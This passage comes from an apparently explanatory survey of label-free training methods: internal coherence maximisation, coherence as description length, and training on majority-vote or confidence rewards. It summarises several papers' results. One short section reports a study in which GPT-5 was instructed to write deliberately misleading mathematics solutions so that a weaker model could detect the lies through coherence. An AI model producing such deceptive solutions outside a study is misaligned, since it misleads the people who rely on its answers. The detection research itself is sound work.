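2. **Draw an example.** It may be new or already labelled, so the search can revisit earlier mistakes. A new example that is logically related to a labelled one is about 100 times as likely to come up.
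3. **Label it.** Choose the label that the model finds more probable given all the others.
4. **Repair contradictions.** For a contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of the two labels and pick the one with the highest *U*.
5. **Accept or reject.** Let Δ be the change in *U*. If it is positive, keep the new set. Otherwise, keep it with probability *e*<sup>Δ/*T*</sup>.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some bad moves early on so that it doesn't get stuck. The temperature *T* falls as the step number *n* rises:

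$$T = \max\left(0.01,\ \frac{10}{1 + 0.99\log n}\right)$$

If a change lowers *U* by 2, the search accepts it 82% of the time at the first step and 21% of the time at the thousandth.

Repairing before comparing helps when the existing labels are wrong. Suppose an incorrect solution is already labelled "True". Labelling the correct solution to the same problem "True" then creates a contradiction. The repair step tries changing the old label before the comparison, so that the old mistake doesn't count against the new label.

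Each new label adds a negative term to the score *U*, so *U* can rise only if the new label makes the others easier to predict or removes a contradiction. At α = 50, a label with probability 0.9 lowers *U* by 5.3 on its own. If that label had no effect on the others, the search would accept it less than 2% of the time at the thousandth step. Wen and colleagues report that a large α usually gives better labels but can lead to constant rejections, so they sometimes reduce it.

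The number of random starting labels also matters. With none, the model fails to identify the task and does little better than chance. If the whole dataset starts with random labels, the search often gets stuck on a bad set of labels. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately because later steps could correct those labels.

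### Accuracy with ICM labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. For GSM8K, the model judged whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, including its intermediate steps. For TruthfulQA, it judged whether an answer to a question was true. For Alpaca, it chose which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. The fourth task, author gender, was the blog-post comparison described earlier.

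On the first three tasks, ICM labelled between 2,048 and 2,560 training examples. The researchers then fine-tuned one of Meta's open Llama 3.1 models on these labels, using the 8-billion-parameter version for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter version for the others. For author gender, they put the labelled examples in the prompt instead. The table gives the percentage correct on separate test examples:

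| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels (human labels for Alpaca) | 78.1 | 92.0 | 65.5 | 80.5 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o, majority of ten answers | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |

ICM came within about one point of gold labels on three tasks. On author gender, its accuracy was well above the human annotators' 60%. ICM also beat human labels on Alpaca, but each human training label came from one person, while each test label came from a majority of four. The Alpaca result shows that ICM can beat a single crowdworker's judgement, which is a lower standard than careful human labelling.

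With no examples, the pretrained models scored close to chance, at 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. ICM also did better than Meta's chat versions of Llama, although Wen, Ankner and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the work, that Meta probably didn't train those models directly on these tasks.

Contrast-consistent search, the earlier method that reads a model's activations, reached 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. Those figures come from using gold labels to choose the better of its two possible labelings. ICM doesn't need this choice, probably because the words "True" and "False" already mean something to the model.

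These results looked too good, so Wen and colleagues suspected that gold labels had leaked into the training. They copied the data into a file without labels and reran the method. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code on a different model.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether the models were insensitive to wrong labels. For each dataset, they flipped gold labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as ICM's. ICM's labels worked substantially better than these as examples in a prompt. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the concept, so even the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can use.

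Removing the logical rules lowered accuracy moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended with the same label on every example. Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance and that the rules mainly prevent failures like the one on Alpaca.

### A reward model and an assistant

ICM as described can't handle long texts, because all the labelled examples must fit into one prompt. To label the conversations used in training a commercial assistant, Wen and colleagues replaced prompting with fine-tuning. The model first labels every example, and a program divides the examples into groups, keeping logically related ones together. For each group, the researchers train a model on all the other groups and use it to relabel the one left out. Where the new labels contradict each other, they keep the one the model is most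 confident in and change the rest to fit it. They then repeat the process. It keeps a label if a model trained on the other groups would predict it, which approximates mutual predictability without a separate training run for every example.

With this version, they trained reward models from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, and compared them on the RewardBench benchmark with reward models trained on production-quality human labels. ICM with 5,000 unlabelled comparisons beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. Against models trained on 5,000 human labels, ICM was slightly ahead for Haiku and behind for Sonnet. Much of ICM's deficit with Sonnet came from two hard test sets, one of chat comparisons and one of mathematics. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on these, but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

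Similarly, the assistant trained from Claude 4 Sonnet scored higher on chat and safety than an assistant trained with human labels, but lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues expect such weaknesses where the pretrained model lacks the relevant ability, because ICM can only bring out abilities the model already has.

The paper's first version, from 2025, reported more favourable results. Its assistant was based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and its reward model on the older Claude 3 Haiku. ICM labelled 6,000 comparisons from a set of nearly 400,000. An initial reward model was trained on those and labelled the rest, and the final reward model was trained on the full set. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for the human-supervised reward model. In head-to-head comparisons graded by another production reward model, the ICM assistant beat the human-supervised one 60% of the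 time. Both were far behind the public Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had been trained for much longer and beat the human-supervised assistant 92% of the time. The later results suggest that the advantage over human labels doesn't necessarily grow with a stronger model.

### How much simpler methods recover

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM produce the gains. They measured how much of the gap between an unaided model and one given gold labels each method could close:

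$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy with no examples}}{\text{accuracy with gold labels} - \text{accuracy with no examples}}$$

If a model scores 50% without examples and 70% with gold labels, a method that reaches 65% recovers 75% of the gap.

The simplest method they tried was to put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, half of them "True" and half "False". A second method, bootstrapping, uses the model's own predictions as the examples for its next predictions. These are the results across GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca:

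| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with logical consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so they must help in another way. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the examples show the model the format and make the task clearer. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one percentage point of the accuracy with gold-labelled examples. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels levelled off at about 61%, while gold labels raised it to about 68%.

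Bootstrapping closed most of the remaining gap on GSM8K. The model first labels some examples without help. The researchers put eight of these in a prompt, again half "True" and half "False", and the model labels a new batch. They use 128 examples from that batch for the final predictions. Between rounds, a program enforces the logical rules. For instance, if two solutions to the same problem give different answers, only the one the model rates more likely to be correct can keep the label "True".

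For fine-tuning, the model trained on 512 of these labels at a time and then helped label the next 512. On Alpaca and GSM8K, even fine-tuning on the model's first unaided guesses, once they were made consistent, worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on gold labels. Using only the most confident predictions as examples made little difference after several rounds.

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping and logical consistency are the most useful parts of ICM, whereas Wen and colleagues mainly credited mutual predictability. The two explanations overlap, because bootstrapping also chooses each label in light of other labels, so the resulting labels are probably easier to predict from one another. If Shrivastava and colleagues are right, a developer may not need to compute the mutual-predictability score.

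The success of random labels seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that random errors do more harm than ICM's errors. The number of examples may explain this. A few examples can show the model what kind of task it faces, whatever their labels are. Wen and colleagues used as many as would fit in the prompt, 160 for Alpaca, and with that many the model may rely more on what the labels have in common.

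### Larger datasets

The match with gold labels also depends on having little training data. GSM8K and Alpaca offer more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with gold labels rose by roughly ten percentage points. Their label-free methods improved by less, and in most cases not at all. Some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes over the data. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented this fall, but the larger dataset still did not improve accuracy.

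The likely reason is that 2,000 gold labels mostly help the model use what it already knows, while 30,000 can teach it something new. A label-free method has no source for that new information. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM itself on the larger sets.

### Reproduction, cost and leaked labels

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran ICM using the original code, with settings its developers confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65% and then gradually fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have given better labels, but a developer without gold labels can't tell when accuracy peaks. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues about similar problems.

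They also found that the method needs a lot of computation. Scoring a set takes one model prediction per labelled example, and the search rescores the set at every step. Labelling *n* examples therefore takes at least about *n*²/2 predictions, or roughly 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. On four high-end graphics processors, labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Wen and colleagues report two to four steps per example. The first version of their paper called these steps forward passes, but the current version calls them iterations, and one iteration can require hundreds of forward passes.

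A stray space at the end of ICM's prompts may have lowered its scores. Llama models usually attach a space to the start of the next word, so after a loose space they tend to predict a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space after it, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labelled ones. Differences in the prompts may also partly explain why two groups reported different accuracies at predicting author gender. Without examples, Wen and colleagues measured about 65% and Shrivastava and colleagues about 75%. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 78% with gold labels, so on their figures label-free methods had only about three points to gain.

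The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation* describes the logical rule as forbidding two different answers to the same question from both being true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule actually came from the gold labels and required two answers to receive the same label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't.

For example, the dataset includes London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as answers to the question of which is the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. All four have the same gold label, so the rule allows only "all true" or "all false". A model that has learned that London is a capital can then label all four correctly, even if it has learned nothing about Saint Petersburg. "All true" is also an obvious contradiction, which makes it harder to predict. Some of ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA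 may come from this leak of gold-label information, and so may some of the gains from consistency in the later experiments, which used the same rule for comparison.

### Coherence as a short description

None of these experiments explains why labels that fit together should also be correct. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose an explanation based on the joint probability of all the answers. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

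$$\chi(D) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 P\big(y_n \mid x_n,\ (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_{n-1}, y_{n-1})\big)$$

Each answer's probability depends only on the answers before it, so the sum of the answers' log probabilities is, by the chain rule, the log probability of the whole set under the pretrained model.

The most probable set of answers can differ from the set of individually most probable answers. In an example from the paper, a person chooses sauces for a burger and for fries. She has mayonnaise on both with a probability of 0.3. Otherwise, she has mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries, and each of these four combinations has a probability of 0.175. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most probable pair, even though mayonnaise is the least likely sauce for each food separately, at 0.3 against 0.35 for each alternative.

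In information theory, an ideal code needs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to describe something with probability *p*, so the mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits and each of the other pairs 2.51. Describing 1,000 labels that the model can't predict at all takes 1,000 bits. If the model can predict each label from the earlier ones with probability 0.9, describing them takes about 152 bits. Choosing the most coherent labels therefore means choosing those with the shortest description under the model's probabilities.

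Machine learning often uses regularisation, a penalty on complicated explanations meant to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. Coherence works as a penalty of this kind. It has the same form as the term −log *P*(*R*) in the earlier discussion of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior.

ICM's score differs from the joint probability because it predicts each label from all the others, including those that come later. Suppose two answers have a joint probability of only 0.001, but each makes the other certain. Their mutual predictability is zero, the best possible score, even though describing the pair takes about ten bits. The score measures how well the answers predict each other, but not how unlikely the pair was to begin with. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two scores nearly agree on large datasets if a moderate number of labels already gives the model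 all the information it needs. But ten bits is also a small part of the total in a large dataset, so the joint probability gives only modest protection against an unlikely concept that fits the examples well.

Bootstrapping is closely related to the same quantity. If the model draws each new answer according to its probabilities given all the earlier ones, the probability of producing any complete set of answers equals that set's joint probability. This helps explain why bootstrapping can work without an explicit coherence score.

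### What the theorem assumes

Qiu and colleagues first prove a limit on how much a set of answers can mislead someone who checks a sample of it. Let *L* be the length of the set's description in bits and *N* the number of randomly chosen examples with gold labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on the sample differs from accuracy on the whole set by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

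For *N* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, a 150-bit description gives a limit of 39 percentage points, and a 1,000-bit description gives a limit of 100 points, which is no guarantee.

The main theorem of Qiu and colleagues applies to a learner that has some gold labels and picks the answers that best combine accuracy on those labels with a short description. They prove that a lower bound on the learner's accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available prior because it has learned from so much text.

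The theorem rests on conditions that limit what it says about ICM:

- **It requires gold labels for the task.** ICM uses none.
- **It covers only extremely unlikely outcomes.** The quantity log<sub>2</sub>(1/δ) has to be much larger than the description length. If the description takes 150 bits and log<sub>2</sub>(1/δ) is 1,500, the main penalty in the bound is √(3000/*N*). With 3,000 gold labels the penalty is 1, so the bound says nothing useful, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 300,000.
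- **It treats the order of examples as irrelevant.** A language model's predictions can change when the examples in its prompt appear in a different order, so the chain rule holds only approximately.

Qiu and colleagues add that raising a lower bound doesn't guarantee the best results. Another form of regularisation could do better on ordinary tasks, and they haven't compared coherence with the alternatives.

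One conjecture about why methods without gold labels work is that the pretrained model already contains the effect of the labelled information in its training data, so maximising coherence alone amounts to learning from that information with a penalty for complexity. This should hold when the number of unlabelled examples is about as large as the effective number of similar labelled ones. The argument assumes that training loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of errors and that averages settle down in large datasets, without proving either for language models.

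### Tests of the theory

Qiu and colleagues used coherence to try to detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest or deliberately misleading solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and a much weaker model with 0.6 billion parameters computed their probabilities. The weak model rated the misleading solutions as more probable when it read each solution separately, but the honest ones gained more probability when it read the group together. This supports the idea that lies are harder to make consistent with one another than truths. However, GPT-5 was instructed to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might produce more consistent lies.

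They also used coherence to improve answers. A small Llama model answered 100 GSM8K questions and then repeatedly revised some answers after reading the others. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires gold labels. On separate test questions, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

Coherence can also favour answers that share a style over answers that suit their questions, because a shared style makes answers easier to predict from one another. In an experiment that the researchers describe as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, and an explanation of photosynthesis became "a sacred invitation".

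The same can happen with false beliefs. For coherence to help, Qiu and colleagues require the true answers to have a shorter description than an average set of answers drawn from the pretrained model. The model may still get individual questions wrong, because related answers can correct those errors. But if a misconception runs consistently through the training text, the false answers may have the shorter description, and a better search would then find them more reliably. Shrivastava and colleagues raise the same concern and note that their datasets were favourable, with balanced labels and no competing feature that stood out more than the truth. Canavan and colleagues later ran stress tests in which accuracy fell when such a feature was present.

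## Why wrong majority votes can still improve a model

Training on a wrong majority vote makes a model less likely to answer that problem correctly. Yet Zuo and colleagues trained a model on majority votes, and it became more accurate on MATH-500 than the votes it had started from. Two accounts from 2026 address this puzzle. The first follows one prompt through training, and the second adds up the effects of all the prompts in a batch.

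### How a vote reinforces itself

He and colleagues start from a standard objective, in which the policy seeks reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its current version π<sub>k</sub>:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

Here β sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy has a known form, which multiplies the probability of each rollout by *e*<sup>r/β</sup> and rescales the results to sum to 1:

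$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_k(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

With a majority-vote reward, this factor is *e*<sup>1/β</sup> for rollouts that end in the winning answer and 1 for all others. If the winning answer has a total probability of *p*, its new probability is

$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

In the earlier example of eight rollouts, five ended in 50 and three in 40. Suppose the policy's probability of answering 50 is also 5/8, or 0.625, and β is 1. Each full round then multiplies the odds of the winning answer by *e*<sup>1/β</sup>, about 2.72 here, whether that answer is right or wrong. The probability of answering 50 rises to 0.82 after one round, 0.92 after two and 0.97 after three.

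The growth compounds because each round penalizes distance from the latest policy. If every round penalized distance from the original model instead, the best value would stay at 0.82.

Real training takes a small step each round and covers only part of the distance to *p*\*. He and colleagues prove that *p* still converges to 1 under two assumptions:

- **The majority is stable.** The same answer wins the vote in every round.
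- **Learning is effective.** Every update raises *p*. The proof needs slightly more than this, namely that each update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to *p*\*.

Once *p* is close to 1, the remaining gap shrinks each round by a factor of at most about

$$1 - \eta\,\big(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\big)$$

With β = 1, the factor is 0.37 if every update reaches *p*\*, and 0.94 if every update covers a tenth of the distance. The theorem's stated rate, *e*<sup>−1/β</sup>, applies only to the first case. In the limit, the policy always gives the answer that won the first vote. The solutions that lead to this answer keep their relative probabilities.

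He et al. checked this by training a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The most common answer to each problem started with between 7% and 15% of the rollouts. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and passed 98% by step 50, and the same answer remained the most common throughout.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar result for any unreliable checker. They define *J* as the fraction of correct solutions that earn a reward minus the fraction of wrong solutions that do. In their model, checker errors slow learning when *J* is positive, but correct solutions still become dominant. When *J* is negative, wrong solutions do. They found the same reversal at zero when training on Python problems with artificial noise. A wrong vote always has a negative *J* on its own prompt, because it rewards some wrong solutions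 and no correct ones. If 40 is the right answer in the eight-rollout example, *J* is −1.

For questions with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* derives an upper bound on the error of a model trained on vote-based preferences. One term in the bound is the share of prompts on which the policy's most probable answer is wrong. Neither more rollouts nor more training data reduces this term. But the bound describes the worst case, and a model's actual error can be much lower.

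### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems. The reward was the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens, so these runs tested confidence rather than voting. They then checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

Training changed whether this answer was correct on only 3 of the 25 problems. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct.

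He et al. next used six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was usually wrong. They trained the model on each problem alone and tested it on two problems left out of that run. Both test answers went from wrong to right, even as training reinforced errors on the training problem.

These two test problems were a favourable choice. They were the two that had gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model's most confident solutions to them were already mostly correct. Any training that made the model more confident in general could have corrected them. The experiment still shows that an update from one problem can change the answer to another, an effect that the formula for *p*\* leaves out.

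In a third experiment, He et al. trained a model on its own majority votes. They picked 32 problems on which the model's 64-sample vote was wrong and the winning answer had more than 40% of the samples. During training, the votes matched the gold label on one or two problems in a few early steps and on none after step 100, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

### Many prompts, one update

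*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that the effect of a wrong label depends on the rest of the batch. Each prompt in the batch produces a gradient, a direction in which to change the model's parameters. Training adds up these gradients and changes the parameters once, so every prompt affects the model's answers to every other prompt.

A prompt's own gradient has little influence on its answer. With batches of 64 to 128 prompts, it accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in that prompt's output on two Qwen3 models, and for 0.83% on a Llama model with a batch of 64. These percentages understate the influence because the measure grows with the square of the step. Measured as distance, 0.38% corresponds to about 6%.

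Wilson and colleagues examined the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, which included 76 usable prompts with a wrong majority. By a linear estimate, the update from the votes still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them. They also measured the cosine between the update and each prompt's own gold gradient, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The prompt's own mislabelled gradient added 0.007 to this cosine, and the other prompts added 0.075, almost the same as the 0.074 they would have added with gold labels.

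To describe the whole batch, Wilson and colleagues split the update from the votes into a part along the gold-label update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - \lambda)\, G_{\text{gold}} + E_{\perp}$$

The number λ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. *E*<sub>⊥</sub> is the misdirection, and *R* is its length divided by the length of the gold update. The cosine between the two updates is then

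$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1 - \lambda}{\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2 + R^2}}$$

Shrinkage below 1 acts much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection changes what the model learns, and its size depends on how the errors add up:

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

*B* is the number of prompts, and ε is the fraction with a wrong majority. The typical length is *s<sub>e</sub>* for the sideways errors and *s<sub>g</sub>* for the gold gradients. Alignment, roughly the average cosine between two prompts' vectors, is ρ<sub>g</sub> for the gold gradients and ρ<sub>e</sub> (the error coherence) for the errors.

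Suppose 30% of 256 prompts have wrong labels, all the vectors have length 1, the gold alignment is 0.02, and there is no error alignment or shrinkage. The roughly 77 error vectors point in unrelated directions, so they mostly cancel and their sum has length about √77, or 8.8. The 256 gold gradients are only slightly aligned, but their sum has length 39.5, compared with 16 if they were unrelated. *R* is therefore 0.22 and the cosine about 0.98.

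The next table keeps the same assumptions but varies the batch size, and adds a case in which the errors have an alignment of 0.1:

| Prompts in the batch | Cosine with unrelated errors | Cosine with aligned errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 4,096 | 0.998 | 0.83 |

Unrelated errors grow with the square root of the batch size, whereas the gold signal eventually grows in proportion to the batch size itself. Aligned errors also grow in proportion, so a larger batch can't remove them. *R* then approaches a floor:

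$$R \to \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e}{s_g} \sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

The error rate still matters when errors are aligned, because the floor is proportional to ε.

### Comparing updates from votes and gold labels

Wilson and colleagues measured whether real voting errors cancel. They sampled 16 solutions per prompt and stored a compressed gradient for each, which let them calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same solutions.

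A cosine of 1 is too strict a standard here, because most of a prompt's gradient is specific to that prompt. Even two gold updates from different prompts have a cosine well below 1. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the prompts into halves, compared the vote update from one half with the gold update from the other, and corrected for the noise:

$$\text{corrected cosine} = \frac{\text{vote vs gold}}{\sqrt{(\text{gold vs gold}) \times (\text{vote vs vote})}}$$

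This estimates the cosine for a very large batch. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Model | Gold vs gold | Vote vs gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
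| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The corrected value is 1 within error on all five models, though the Llama intervals don't rule out a real difference. The alignments also fit the theory. On Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the gold gradients had an average cosine of 0.022 on prompts with a correct majority and 0.0066 on prompts with a wrong one. The voting errors had cosines of 0.0004 and 0.0002 respectively, about the same as a random reward.

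At the batch size used in training, 256 prompts, the agreement is good but imperfect, with an uncorrected cosine of 0.93 for Qwen3-4B-Base. This figure covers only the 164 prompts with both correct and wrong solutions, because gold labels give no update on the rest. Votes can still give an update on prompts where every solution is wrong, but that update can only reward errors. Including all 256 prompts raised *R* from 0.43 to 0.75, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.89. The corrected cosine remained close to 1, at 0.985.

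Some of the agreement may be unrelated to mathematics. About a third of this model's solutions had no readable answer at the start, and majority votes and gold labels both give those solutions a reward of 0. Training on either would therefore teach the model to finish with a readable answer.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted gold labels. In one test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they flipped the rewards of individual solutions at random. In another, they flipped about the same number using a rule that penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest wrong ones.

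| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The random flips did not change the update's direction, although the 30% estimate was too noisy for a confidence interval. Flipping a fraction ε of the rewards shortens the expected update to 1 − 2ε of its original length, so flipping 30% leaves 40%. *J* is also 1 − 2ε for a checker that makes these random flips, so the batch formula and Rad and colleagues' prompt-level theory agree in this case.

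At 30%, the common rule made the cosine negative. Misdirection alone can only lower a cosine towards zero, so the shrinkage must have exceeded 1. The update had begun to favour short solutions at the expense of correct ones.

The random-flip result is weaker evidence for the batch account than it looks. When each solution has a 30% chance of a flipped reward, correct solutions still earn more than wrong ones on average on every prompt, so a prompt-level account also predicts learning. A wrong majority vote distorts the rewards more than random flips do, because it denies a reward to every correct solution to that problem. The gains on prompts with wrong majorities and the near-zero alignment of the voting errors are better evidence for cancellation.

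In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the harsher kind of wrong label over full training runs, replacing some gold labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, results stayed close to those with clean labels in most settings. At 50% and above, performance fell for Llama on mathematics and for Qwen on graph problems.

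Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a steadier decline. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers it had generated itself, after removing any that turned out to be right. Accuracy fell slightly, by 1.5%, even with 10% wrong labels, and by 9.8% when every label was wrong.

These labels stayed fixed while the model changed, which may make them worse than fresh votes. At step 20 of a voting run, Wilson and colleagues compared the current model's votes with the original model's. The current model's majority was correct on 35% of prompts and the original's on 33%, but the fresh votes gave 98% of the gold update and the old ones only 63%. This is hard to reconcile with Shafayat and colleagues' earlier result, in which fixed votes trained a model about as well as fresh ones.

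### Rewards with a built-in preference

Confidence rewards and reward models can favour the same kind of solution on every prompt, so the batch account expects their errors to add up. Wilson and colleagues compared several such rewards with the majority vote, again on Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Reward | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.997 |
| A trained reward model | 0.982 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 0.975 |
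| Self-certainty (Intuitor), adjusted for length | 0.969 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor), unadjusted | 0.902 |
| Length of the solution | −0.415 |

The reward model's interval, 0.974 to 0.991, lies just below 1. Self-certainty varied more between models. Adjusted for length, it scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models. The Llama models were also the only instruction-tuned ones, so either the model family or the tuning could explain their lower scores.

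The damage from errors depends on their size and whether they oppose the gold update, as well as on their coherence. The reward model's errors had an alignment of 0.054, slightly above the 0.042 to 0.048 for the flips by length, yet its update stayed much closer to the gold update.

### Where the two accounts conflict

The accounts are compatible where they describe different situations. In He and colleagues' single-problem runs, one prompt supplies the whole update, so no other prompt can offset its errors. They also find that training on one problem can correct the model's answer to another, which Wilson and colleagues would expect because the same parameters are used for both.

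The formula for *p*\* and Wilson and colleagues' estimate conflict when a prompt in a large batch has a wrong majority. Under the formula, training lowers the probability of every answer except the majority answer, including the correct one. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the expected gold reward rises on most such prompts. Resolving the conflict depends on whether the majority stays stable, as assumed. In the test of this assumption by He and colleagues, the model trained on one problem at a time, so the test can't show whether the assumption holds when hundreds of other prompts also change the probabilities.

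A test by Wilson and colleagues suggests that training on majority votes can correct wrong majorities on new problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes from other problems and tested it on 134 difficult MATH-500 problems. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of these before training. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of the 66, or 19.7%. Chance variation between samples would give a rate of about 7.3%, based on a comparison of two separate sets of samples from the trained model. Only 3 of the 68 majorities that were correct before training became wrong.

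However, the same kind of training also continued to sharpen the model. In the voting run, the gap between the vote reward and true accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while in the gold-label run it stayed at 0.09 to 0.10. The model in the voting run was therefore putting more weight on wrong majority answers, even as the batch improved its accuracy elsewhere.

The accounts also differ on repeating prompts. Wilson and colleagues expect repetition to be risky because the same errors return and accumulate, but their runs ended before a second pass through the data, so they didn't test repetition. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 wrongly answered problems, repeated hundreds of times, and it still improved. They suggest that such a small dataset changes the model only locally.

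Both accounts expect trouble when a model makes the same mistake on many prompts, as it might with a common misconception.

### Similar steps, different results

Even if votes and gold labels point in almost the same direction at each step, the models they train can differ. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with each reward, using the same prompts in the same order. These are the percentages correct on all of MATH-500 after 20 steps:

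| | Gain in single-answer accuracy | Accuracy of a 64-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 74.7 |
| Majority-vote reward | +23.7 | 77.2 |
| Gold labels | +26.2 | 84.5 |

Training on majority votes produced about 90% of the gain from gold labels when accuracy was measured on single answers, but only about a quarter when it was measured on a 64-sample vote. It mainly taught the model to give its most common answer more reliably, while gold labels did more to change which answer was most common.

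A larger batch would help if the difference came from unrelated errors within each step. Wilson and colleagues doubled the batch to 512 prompts and found no clear improvement, which they can't fully explain. One possibility is that small errors build up over time. Across nine steps, the voting errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The sum of the voting errors also grew slightly faster than it would if the errors were unrelated.

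The training evidence is limited to one model, two runs per reward and at most 26 steps. The cosines also measure agreement between raw gradients, which the optimiser rescales before updating the model. Agreement at each measured step therefore can't rule out the collapse that other researchers have seen in longer runs.

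## Whether the reward signal causes the improvement

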